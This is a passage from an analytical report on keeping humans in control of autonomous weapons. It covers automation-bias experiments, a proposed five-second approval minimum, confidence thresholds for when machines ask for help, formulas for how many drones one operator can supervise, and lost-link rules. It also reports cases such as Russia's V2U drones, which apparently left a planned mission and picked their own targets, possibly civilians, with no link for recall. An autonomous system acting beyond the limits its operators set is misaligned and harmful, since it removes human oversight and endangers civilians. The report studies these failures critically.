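Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Trust in the AI seems to rise with a little knowledge and then fall with more. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance on advice rather than error.

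Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. Cadets also followed advice nearly twice as often when its source had been extensively tested, while testing made almost no difference to the public.

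Military education may explain the gap, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets answered three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They also did better in practice rounds, with 77% correct against the public's 52%, although the estimates adjust for this.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Since the advice was correct in only about half of all trials, this would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. But the figure probably includes many people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had no reason to change it.

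Even operators with the public's error rate would stop most of the wrong targets proposed by a weapon in approval mode. If the weapon proposed 20 wrong targets in every 1,000, people who accepted 18% of them would let through about four. But participants in these experiments made their own judgement before they saw any advice, whereas an operator in approval mode usually sees the machine's proposal first. Students in Mercado and colleagues' experiment did see the recommendation first, and they accepted between 19% and 45% of wrong plans, depending on the display. At those rates, operators would approve four to nine of the 20 wrong targets.

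Trained professionals might be less prone to automation bias in their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the result, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Incentives can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Patriot crews had a lot at stake.

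Few experiments compare approval and veto directly, and their results conflict. In a 2002 experiment by Ruff and colleagues, approval did better than both veto and manual control. In a simulation where one operator managed four uncrewed aircraft, veto scored best on several measures but led aircraft to destroy more friendly targets, which is the more worrying result for weapons.

Veto mode may have another weakness. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. An operator in veto mode can cause a death by doing nothing, whereas approval mode requires the operator to act.

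### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. Commanders could waive the rule for a mission if they notified Congress. The rule would exempt systems that intercept incoming munitions, such as Trophy, which protects vehicles from rockets.

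ARI's five-second minimum comes mainly from research on drivers who take back control of automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds can hardly understand the road, and they gain little from having more than about seven. ARI accepts that operators also need training, a good display and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

A fixed minimum would rule out approvals given too quickly for any thought, and investigators could check it against a log. But it is doubtful that five seconds is enough for a real judgement. An operator may have to decide whether a truck carries soldiers or a family, which is harder than a driver's task of seeing where the other cars are. Horowitz and Kahn gave people 7 or 10 seconds just to compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. If the link takes three seconds in total, as in the earlier example, the operator has only two seconds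 left, which is less than ARI's lower bound.

ARI uses the Tornado case to support its argument, and puts the time from detection to impact at under ten seconds. The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, which supports a different conclusion. They had 12 times the proposed minimum and still fired, because they lacked the codes, the wider picture of the airspace and the training to suspect a false alarm.

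The bigger problem is that the exemption for incoming munitions depends on the machine's identification of the target, which the operator is supposed to check. Patriot had classified both friendly aircraft as incoming missiles, so under the exemption neither engagement would have had to wait.

Some defences need an exemption. If a ship's gun can hit a missile only within 2 kilometres, and the missile flies at 700 metres a second, the gun has less than three seconds to fire. Ballistic missiles usually leave more time. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for its Al Hussein. Five seconds is at most 3% of those flights, although a crew doesn't have the whole flight to decide. Congress could therefore limit the exemption to weapons that would miss their only chance to fire if they waited.

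A delay can also help when the operator adds nothing, because the sensors keep collecting data, which might have saved the Tornado. But a delay doesn't determine what happens if nobody answers. A weapon that waits five seconds and then fires if nobody answers is in veto mode, so a law would have to explicitly require human approval to make it the normal arrangement, as ARI wants.

### When the machine should ask

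The simplest way to make a machine ask is to put a threshold in its order, as the commander of the robot ambulance did with the 5% limit on detours. This works for things the machine can measure, such as distance, time or remaining battery, but not for situations that nobody thought to set a threshold for.

A more general method uses the machine's confidence. The sentry might call whenever it is less than 90% confident in an identification. For this to work, about nine in ten of the identifications it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. That can stop being true when the surroundings change. According to ARI, the image-recognition software in Project Maven, a Pentagon intelligence programme, had been trained on Middle Eastern data and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added local images.

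In 2023 Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind published *Robots That Ask For Help*, which attached a statistical guarantee to a robot's requests. A language model lists possible next steps and scores each one. To set a threshold for these scores, people first test the model on *n* situations where they know the right step, and record the score it gives that step. They rank the recorded scores from highest to lowest and use the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the tolerated error rate. With 99 tests and a tolerated error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th score.

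In a new situation, the robot keeps every step that scores at or above the threshold. If exactly one remains, it acts, and otherwise it asks. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the sentry scores three meanings of "stop": 0.6 for blocking the road, 0.3 for reporting and 0.1 for firing. It keeps the first two and asks which one the platoon meant. At least 90% of the time, the steps the robot keeps will include the right one.

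In later work, Liang and colleagues (2024) cut unnecessary questions by having the language model reason from stored examples before scoring its options. Zhao and colleagues (2024) adjusted the threshold during use, so that a robot asked more often when its human teacher's behaviour changed. The robots in these studies did everyday manual tasks, where a mistake usually means picking up the wrong object.

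The guarantee has serious gaps for a weapon. It assumes that new situations come from the same mix as the tests, and an enemy will try to create situations that don't. It is also an average, so a sentry that was right 95% of the time overall could still mishandle every ambulance if ambulances made up less than 5% of the traffic. Stricter guarantees require more tests, at least 999 for a tolerated error of one in 1,000. Adjusting the threshold during use helps only once someone has supplied the right answer, which may be after the attack.

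### Too many calls and missed calls

Any threshold involves a tradeoff between unnecessary calls and missed ones. In this invented example, the sentry observes 1,000 objects between 22:00 and 05:12, and its order does not cover ten of them.

| Setting | Necessary calls made | Unnecessary calls | Necessary calls missed | Average time between calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 9 | 198 | 1 | 2 minutes |
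| Middle | 7 | 50 | 3 | 8 minutes |
| Sparing | 4 | 10 | 6 | 31 minutes |

The best threshold depends on the operator as well as the machine. The cautious setting misses only one of the ten cases, but just 4% of its calls are necessary, and an operator who hears a call every two minutes may start approving them by habit. If that operator handled 60% of the necessary calls correctly, about five of the ten cases would end well. With an operator on the middle setting who handled 90% correctly, about six would.

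Experiments with uncrewed vehicles support the concern about workload. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* tested three rates at which software prompted operators to consider new plans. Frequent prompts could raise operators' workload so much that the whole system performed worse.

There is less evidence about missed calls. Kahn and colleagues note that their design couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A commander who relies on a weapon to ask is exposed to those errors. As a precaution, people can inspect a random sample of the cases in which the weapon didn't call. If the platoon reviewed 50 of the decisions the sentry made without calling each night, it could find out whether the sentry was missing things, though perhaps too late to act on them that night.

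### Stopping or redirecting a weapon

To stop a weapon after release, someone with the authority to act has to notice a problem and send a command that the weapon can receive and authenticate. The weapon must also be able to end its attack safely. A drone can turn back, and some missiles can destroy themselves, but an ordinary artillery shell can do neither.

The operator has to recognise a mistake and send the abort command before impact. If recognising it takes 25 seconds and sending the command takes five, a 40-second missile flight leaves ten seconds to spare, but a 25-second flight ends before the operator can abort. Army investigators thought the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile that hit the F/A-18, but Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the crew knew what they had engaged.

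Redirecting a weapon takes longer than stopping it because the operator is in effect giving a new order and must again check how the machine has interpreted it. An operator who doubts a target should usually stop the attack first and choose another target later.

A working recall command, which the Geneva drafts on deactivation were meant to ensure, is no use if people are reluctant to send it. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* argues that people who disagree with a capable machine will increasingly doubt their own judgement as machines improve. This fits a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

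This hesitation can be reasonable. Suppose 99% of a weapon's proposed attacks are correct, an operator judges 90% of targets correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When the operator objects to a proposal, the weapon is right 11 times in 12. The operator should stop the attack only if hitting a wrong target is more than 11 times as bad as missing a right one. That may well be true when the target could be a bus full of civilians.

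If the system instead had Patriot's record in Iraq, where nine of 11 engagements were correct, the same operator's objection would be right two times in three. Operators therefore need to know how often the system's proposed attacks have been wrong in conditions like the present ones. A general reputation for accuracy, such as Patriot had in 2003, can mislead them badly.

Operators should also give more weight to an objection based on information the machine lacks. The Lieber Institute describes a Soviet officer who declined to report a nuclear strike that a computer had warned of, although the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The officer had considered information that the computer didn't have, and the warning was false. People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. Kahn and colleagues say that in 1988 the Aegis system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian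 airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

Blame also affects the choice. The Lieber Institute wants armed forces to hold people responsible for unjustified interventions and to excuse those that were reasonable at the time. That is fair in principle, but an operator with ten seconds to decide may remember only that stopping an attack can end a career. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case faced a reprimand for failing to stop an attack. A commander could reduce the pressure by promising before release that nobody will be punished for stopping an attack in good faith. That promise would be riskier on a ship under missile attack, because a single mistaken intervention could let a missile through and sink it.

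## Working out how many weapons one person can supervise

An operator supervising one weapon can be ready whenever contact is needed. An operator with several may be busy with another weapon, so a commander who orders contact every 25 minutes may not get it. Suppose each contact with the sentry at the bridge takes a soldier five minutes. With contact every 25 minutes, five sentries at five bridges would fill the soldier's whole watch, and a sixth would make some contacts late. If the commander wanted contact every five minutes, each sentry would need its own soldier. The contact interval therefore helps determine how many people a unit needs.

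### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. The usual estimate divides the time a machine can be left alone, its neglect time (NT), by the interaction time (IT) it then needs from a person, and adds one:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

Suppose a drone can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. During those 12 minutes, its operator can attend to six other drones for 2 minutes each. One person can therefore supervise seven drones, but without a break.

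Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that this estimate is too high because machines also spend time waiting for the person. They add a waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

With one minute of waiting in each interaction, the answer falls to 12 / (2 + 1) + 1 = 5 drones. This version counts the wait as time the operator loses, which is fair when the operator hasn't noticed that a drone needs help. It is less fair when a drone waits because the operator is busy with another one, since that time is already counted as the other drone's interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction.

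Both versions assume an operator who never stops working. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance declined significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example without waiting, five drones would take up 71% of the operator's time, so an operator who had to stay below 70% could supervise only four.

### What the formula leaves out

The basic formula works best if machines need help one at a time. If each of the seven drones needs attention for a seventh of the time, at random, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time. In combat the requests are less random, because one enemy attack can trigger them all at once. Suppose seven weapons in veto mode each propose a target with a 30-second countdown, and the operator needs 10 seconds to judge each one. The operator can judge three before the countdowns end, and the other four weapons fire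 at targets that no one has considered. In approval mode those four would hold fire, but their targets might escape or attack first.

An operator who switches from one weapon to another also has to remember or work out what the new one is doing. Cummings and Mitchell count this as part of interaction time, but they couldn't measure it separately because cursor movements didn't show when the operator had understood the new problem. If it added 30 seconds to each two-minute interaction, the fan-out would fall from seven to five.

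Shortening each interaction also raises the fan-out, from 7 to 13 if the interaction time is cut from two minutes to one, and to 73 if it is cut to ten seconds. This is an improvement if a better display lets the operator correct a drone's route faster. But when the interaction is a decision to use force, the operator may need the full two minutes to check for civilians near the target, and the formula would still produce a high fan-out if the operator approved every attack without looking.

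### Experiments with simulated aircraft and missiles

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula with 12 people, nine of them reserve officer trainees or serving military personnel. Each supervised four simulated armed drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones started with assigned routes and targets. The participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened, and most of them also had to give the commands to arm and fire. For three participants, the software armed and fired unless they vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

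Drones spent the most time waiting for people to notice that they needed help. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for working out and sending a solution and 35 seconds for queues. Some participants forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger area. In the busier sessions, including all the waiting lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The 36% drop was for the group with the veto, so people were still unaware of some problems when using the most automated version.

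The group that did worst had software that warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its members became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that they weren't effectively controlling even the four they had. Each group had only three people, so the comparison between them is weak. The experiment never varied the number of drones, so the fan-outs are calculations from measured times.

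In an experiment published in 2007, Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tactical Tomahawk missiles, which can change targets in flight. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three objective measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. The missiles flew themselves. Cummings explains in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* that participants monitored them and redirected them to new targets according to preset rules of engagement and orders from superiors. They had to choose a suitable missile quickly but didn't have to decide whether a target was lawful.

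In the same experiment, superiors sent participants questions by text message, such as how many missiles would hit their targets by a certain time. The experimenters had repeatedly told participants that answering these questions was their least important task, but many did so before dealing with an urgent retargeting. Those who kept answering more than ten seconds after a retargeting alert tended to score lower overall, though the correlation was modest (−0.29). In any command post, a commander who keeps asking an operator for news may therefore reduce the number of weapons the operator can handle.

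*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared these results with those of other studies. It separated three jobs: keeping a vehicle stable, navigating it, and managing the mission, which includes decisions about targets. Software kept the vehicles stable in every study. One operator could manage four or five vehicles when software also gave some help with navigation and a person approved its mission proposals. One operator could manage 8 to 12 when software handled navigation by itself or people could only veto its mission proposals. The figure of 12 came from the Tomahawk experiment, in which people still approved the retargeting, so much of the higher capacity there was due to automatic navigation.

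All these figures came from simulators, and researchers generally relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. In one of the studies, Dunlap and colleagues tested four, six and eight armed drones per operator, with software proposing plans that could include targets. Operators got used to accepting the proposals, which were usually correct, and the drones destroyed more objects that weren't targets under higher levels of automation. The final design limited each operator to four drones.

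No single number suits every task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found the benefit of adding robots to a simulated search levelled off at about eight, but thought the limit depended heavily on the task. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues also consider a universal limit impractical, and they studied how changes in the number affect workload. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewers had to report its colour and rate their workload.

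Adding or removing a few drones between clips hardly affected viewers' accuracy, although their workload tended to stay high after a small decrease. When the number jumped by eight or more, they became less accurate. This suggests that an operator who suddenly takes over a colleague's weapons may need time to adjust, even if the new total would normally be manageable. However, the viewers gave no orders and only had to notice a missing drone, which software can often do.

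### One commander and a hundred robots

The strongest evidence for much larger numbers comes from OFFSET, a programme in which DARPA tested swarms of small ground robots and drones in mock towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They studied two commanders during the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Both had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017.

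The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town and the swarm. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, and software used these measurements to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (about 3%) showed overload. On the day important visitors watched, 16% of the estimates from the first 35 minutes showed overload, when the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible.

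System faults could add more to a commander's workload than the number of vehicles did. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles through a system that kept failing. At another point, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, and one commander said afterwards, "We were flying blind." Both commanders found it much harder to pick individual vehicles for a task than to let the software choose them.

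The 3% figure has some weaknesses. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from a model of a different task, although one commander considered vision the largest part of the job. Because of rain, four of the 12 shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. When one commander directed more than 100 vehicles, some of those were also simulated. The largest swarm, with 140 real vehicles and 50 simulated ones, had two commanders. Still, one person directed a swarm of about 80 to 90 real vehicles, far more than the earlier experiments would suggest.

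This was possible because the commander decided much less about each vehicle. Adams told Oregon State University that a commander selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it. The commander might order a group to survey a building, and software would choose the vehicles and plan their routes. Printed tags stood for enemies, civilians and explosives. When a vehicle read a tag, its software looked up the meaning and triggered any required response. The commander could send vehicles to deal with an enemy, but never had to judge from a blurred picture whether someone was an enemy.

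Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more mistakes and so add to the commander's workload. They expect that even a few live video feeds would also add to it. In earlier OFFSET exercises, video was of little use outdoors because of poor images, limited bandwidth and lost connections. A person approving a real attack would probably need video, so the hundred-vehicle result doesn't show that one person could approve attacks by a hundred vehicles.

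The commander also had help from people who watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and ran the communications. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by an OFFSET team, lists five roles: a swarm commander, an operator who turned the mission plan into tactics, a "health engineer" who monitored the network and the vehicles, a field operations officer and field support staff. In that team, the commander followed the mission on screen but didn't directly command the swarm.

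### Pilots and front-line crews

Recent trials with combat aircraft have used much smaller numbers. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 fighter pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet, over a Nevada test range (Defense One, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*, 2025). The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes a later test in which the pilot ordered the drone to manoeuvre, change its route, fly patrols and carry out simulated engagements. The drone's maker, General Atomics (2026), announced a similar test with an F-35 in May.

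In each test, one pilot worked with one drone. The tests showed that the radio link and the controls worked, but not how many drones a pilot could supervise while also flying a fighter. If each drone needed 2 minutes of attention after every 12 minutes alone, as in the earlier example, a pilot who could spare a fifth of the time could manage only one. The Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge aims to have one operator for a whole mixed fleet, but has no published results yet.

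In Ukraine, a single small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it flies a pre-programmed path, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an article from *The Economist* reprinted in *The Straits Times*. The Ukrainian firm Swarmer reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with one operator and three drones. The operator used a scout drone to find a target, and two bombers attacked it automatically. Swarmer says it has tested swarms of up to 25 drones. Some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because radio networks that let so many drones share data are hard to build.

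The figure of six people per drone includes those who maintain it, while Swarmer's figure of one person for three drones counts only the person at the controls, so comparing the two doesn't show how many people Swarmer saves. A unit that flew three drones with one operator in total and two ground crew for each drone would need seven people, or more than two per drone, and its supplier could truthfully advertise one operator for three drones. Covering night watches and rest takes more people. One OFFSET commander reported feeling physically tired near the end of shifts longer than three hours, partly from standing up. If a unit changed operators every three hours, a watch from 22:00 to 05:12 would take three of them.

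### Supervising movement and judging attacks

The published ratios mostly measure how many machines a person can direct and keep track of, and are much less informative about how many attacks a person can judge properly.

| Setting | Machines per person | What the person decided |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated air-defence mission | 4 | Routes and timing, and whether to fire at targets assigned beforehand |
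| Simulated Tomahawk missiles | Up to 12 | Which missile to redirect, under set rules and orders |
| OFFSET | About 100, some simulated | Which plans and tactics to use, with printed tags as targets |
| F-22 tests | 1 | Manoeuvres, routes, patrols and simulated engagements |
| Swarmer in combat | 3 | Which target the scout had found |

In the simulated air-defence mission, people judged whether firing was appropriate mainly by checking the drone's position, timing and assigned target. Dunlap and colleagues came closer to measuring judgement by counting attacks on objects that weren't targets, and they settled on four drones. A commander planning how many weapons an operator should approve attacks for would therefore do better to start from four than from 100, though the figure comes from a simulator and may still be too high.

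The number of weapons one operator can supervise depends on how often each weapon proposes an attack. Suppose a proper judgement takes three minutes and the operator should be busy no more than 70% of the time. The operator then has 42 minutes in each hour for judging attacks, enough for 14 judgements. If each weapon proposes an attack once every two hours, the operator can cover 28 weapons. If an enemy assault makes each weapon propose one every ten minutes, the operator can cover only two. A unit staffed for quiet days would have far too few operators during the assault, when mistakes are also most likely.

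Supporters of swarms can reply that one judgement may cover several drones. The Straits Times describes Pasika, a Ukrainian system whose drones circle in an area until the operator identifies targets and tells them to strike. With software from the company Auterion, the operator selects a target and the drones coordinate the rest. If one drone is lost, another takes over. If five drones attack each target, an operator making 14 judgements an hour could direct 70 drones and still consider every target.

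This is a good reason to count decisions rather than drones, provided the swarm attacks only what the operator chose. If the operator instead gives 25 drones an area and lets them find their own targets, one order could lead to 25 attacks that nobody has judged individually. A report of "one operator, 25 drones" could describe either arrangement.

A commander can keep the number of judgements manageable without shrinking the swarm. For example, 25 drones could search while only three have permission to propose attacks, or one person could direct the drones' movement while others judge the targets. Dividing the work between people also adds to it, because they must keep each other informed. When the two OFFSET commanders shared a swarm, one reported less work and the other reported more, partly because of the extra talking.

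To find out whether an operator could have judged a strike properly, an investigator should ask how many proposed attacks reached the operator in the minutes before it and how long the operator spent on each. The number of drones is not enough to establish this, because an operator supervising 25 may have had ten minutes to consider the only target of the night, while one supervising three may have had four seconds.

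## Planning for the loss of communication

A weapon in lost link can neither send messages to its operators nor receive messages from them, so it can act only on the order it already has. Unless the order includes other instructions for lost link, a weapon in approval mode holds fire and one in veto mode fires, just as they do when an operator doesn't answer.

### Why contact fails, and for how long

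In Ukraine, drones usually lose communication because the enemy jams their radio link. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, jammers form a protective dome around their location. Armies once kept them for their most valuable equipment but now also put them in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. A small drone therefore tends to lose contact with its pilot as it nears its target. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that onboard guidance covers the final 100 to 1,000 metres, which takes 5 to 50 seconds at 20 metres per second. In 50 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h could drive nearly 700 metres, so a car that was out of view when onboard guidance took over could reach the target before the drone does.

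Other causes can leave a weapon alone for much longer. The times below are rough illustrations.

| Cause | Time alone | Whether the commander can foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming near the target | Seconds to a minute for a small drone | Often the place, rarely the moment |
| Hills or buildings in the way | Seconds to minutes | Mostly, from a map |
| Distance from the transmitter | Minutes to hours | Yes |
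| Deliberate radio silence | As long as the commander orders | Yes |
| Water, which blocks most radio signals | Hours to days, until the vehicle surfaces | Yes |

A commander who sends an underwater vehicle out for three days knows in advance that news of a truce may not reach it until it surfaces, and can write the order to allow for that. Jamming is harder to plan for because an enemy decides when it starts.

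A link can also fail partly. Hepworth and colleagues list limited bandwidth, delay and unstable signals among the problems that military robots face. A weak link might carry a recall order but no picture, so the operator could stop an attack but not judge a target.

When a weapon receives no messages, the operator may have nothing to send or the link may have failed. The usual remedy is to send a regular signal that confirms the link is working, and to have the weapon treat the link as lost after a set period without that signal. If the period is only five seconds, the weapon may abandon its task whenever it passes behind a hill. With a period of ten minutes, a weapon in veto mode could keep attacking for that long while nobody can object.

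### What the order can tell the weapon to do

Once the weapon treats its link as lost, it can do one of five things.

| Choice | Safety | Law | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Ends the attack, but may bring a live warhead back over friendly troops | Few difficulties | An enemy can send weapons home by jamming them |
| Wait | No attack while it waits | Few difficulties if a person checks the target again afterwards | Keeps the weapon available, but exposed |
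| Continue to a target that a person chose | Depends on what can change in the time left | A person has judged the target, but nobody can cancel the attack | Defeats jamming close to the target |
| Continue searching for new targets | Risk grows with time and area | People must have made the necessary judgements in advance | Needs no link at all |
| Disable itself | Ends the attack, but may drop explosives where people live | Few difficulties if it comes down harmlessly | Loses the weapon, and an enemy may recover it |

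A drone that loses contact can't always return, since many attack drones are built for a one-way flight. An enemy may also be able to follow a returning drone to its crew. Older systems often had a different default. DARPA (2019) explains that a drone that lost contact with its operators would revert to its last programmed mission, which is safe only if that mission is still safe to carry out.

A flying weapon needs more than an instruction to wait when it loses its link, because it will eventually run out of power. The circling Pasika drones that The Straits Times describes, for example, would need a second instruction for when their batteries ran low. If the link came back after twenty minutes, the operator would have to look at the target again.

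Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, is an example of the third choice. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the operator locks the drone onto a target, and software steers it by following a moving object that stands out from the background. If the link fails, the software keeps steering. The software in this version doesn't identify what it is following, so it couldn't detect that it had switched from a truck to a passing bus.

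The Pentagon's directive forbids the fourth choice for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles when communications fail, because only that choice lets a weapon attack something that no person has selected.

The fifth choice resembles the mine treaties' requirement that a weapon become harmless by itself. It suits open water better than a city.

An order can combine these choices and change them as the mission proceeds. A drone might return if it loses contact before its operator has chosen a target, but continue if it is already within ten seconds of the target. The order can also treat movement and force separately. After two minutes of silence, the sentry at the bridge could keep blocking the road but no longer be permitted to use force. The robot ambulance was only choosing a road, so it could safely start its detour when its message failed.

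### What DARPA's CODE programme tested

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme developed software for the fourth choice. The software was meant to let groups of aircraft pursue mobile targets over long distances, on land and at sea, where an enemy had cut off both communications and satellite navigation.

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones stood in for strike aircraft. A human mission commander gave them objectives and supervised them at first. When the testers degraded or cut communications, the aircraft "retained mission plan intent" and continued without live direction. Working behind simulated air defences, they divided up the work, searched for targets, and engaged both planned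 targets and others that appeared unexpectedly.

In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigershark drones flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft. Over four runs, the team switched on virtual targets, threats and countermeasures to test how well the group coped. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind, so the team scaled the simulated threats to match. The US Navy's aviation command then took over the software.

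The tests showed that aircraft could divide up a task and adapt their plan when nobody could reach them, but gave much less evidence about whether the aircraft chose the right targets. The targets in the final demonstration were virtual, and DARPA published no count of how many the aircraft found, missed or wrongly attacked. It also reported no run in which the commander's wishes changed during the blackout, which is when following an old order is most dangerous.

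"Intent" also had a narrow meaning in CODE. An Air Force adviser described the program's tactics as play-based, so the aircraft were combining procedures that people had prepared. Shattuck and Woods had compared army captains' decisions with what their commander would have wanted, but nobody made that comparison for the aircraft.

### Who decided what in Ukraine

Four cases from the war in Ukraine are often cited as steps towards autonomous weapons, but people left different decisions to software in each.

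| Case | What people chose | What software chose | Contact after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on a probable tank, reported in November 2025 | The target | The last part of the path | A pilot, until the link failed by one account |
| V2U drones recovered in late 2025 | Unknown, beyond the launch and the software | Probably the target | No equipment for it found |
| Ukrainian test, about 2024 | The area | The targets, according to a drone maker | None during the attack |
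| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | The petrol station | The aim point | No radio signals detected |

In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank. He said the 20-kilometre strike was impossible without guidance software. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame wrote in Salon that the drone finished the attack after its link was disrupted. The Reuters reporters, Pavlov and Hunder, wrote that drones of this type can fly on without their pilot, but they did not report that this one had to.

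Either way, a person selected the target, but the software had some latitude. Mex said it had learned to recognise objects such as cars and motorcycles, and that if he set a point 2–3 kilometres from a car during the approach, it would adjust to the car. If two cars were close together, the software might in effect choose between them.

Russia's V2U, which it first used in combat in February 2025, probably goes further. Ukraine's military intelligence agency considers the drone's main feature to be its ability to search for and select targets by itself, according to Hubina (2025), *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. An operator could also fly early versions by hand over a mobile phone network, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). CSIS reports that drones recovered in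 June and July 2025 still had modems, but those recovered in October and November had no external communication system.

Those later drones had no modem, so nobody could have corrected or recalled them. The missing modem is weaker evidence that the drones chose their own targets, because a drone with no link can also fly to a fixed point that a person programmed. Their recognition software makes machine selection likely, and CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. Establishing what a particular drone was free to attack would require the instructions loaded before launch.

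The evidence from the best-known V2U attack is even less certain. In May 2025, seven V2Us struck the village of Velykyi Burluk. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has examined recovered V2Us, said that the drones apparently noticed vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, and decided to attack. CSIS accepts that the drones left a planned mission on their own. Long War Journal is more cautious, saying that if the targets were civilian and the drones did choose them, the software may have failed to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its makers may have programmed it to attack both because soldiers on both sides use civilian vehicles. Some V2Us recovered after the attack still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

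Removing the modem also limits what Russia can mean by human control. McAuliffe explains that Russian officials describe human control as the ability to alter a system, deactivate it or restrict its targets. If operators cannot communicate with a drone after launch, they can only restrict its targets beforehand.

The Ukrainian test became public in June 2026, when New Scientist reported an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of a Ukrainian drone company. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut in about ten minutes, then switched to full autonomy with instructions to destroy whatever they recognised in a set area. The operators had no video and could not intervene. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware.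 Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and the people who sent them concluded that the attack had killed a couple of soldiers and destroyed a truck.

No video of the attack exists, and the public account rests mainly on one man who makes drones and wants looser rules. Шподарева (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, wrote only that the drones "may" have killed people. Small Wars Journal also treated the story as unconfirmed, and McAuliffe notes reports that people had programmed the drones beforehand, which casts doubt on whether the machines selected the targets. The date is also uncertain, since Kokhanovskyy put the test about two years before June 2026, but Главком places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which fits 2023 better.

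If his account is right, the order was about as broad as possible. It would have covered a soldier trying to surrender, a medic or a lost Ukrainian patrol. The order relied on the belief that only enemy fighters were in the area, and nobody could revise that belief once the drones had switched over.

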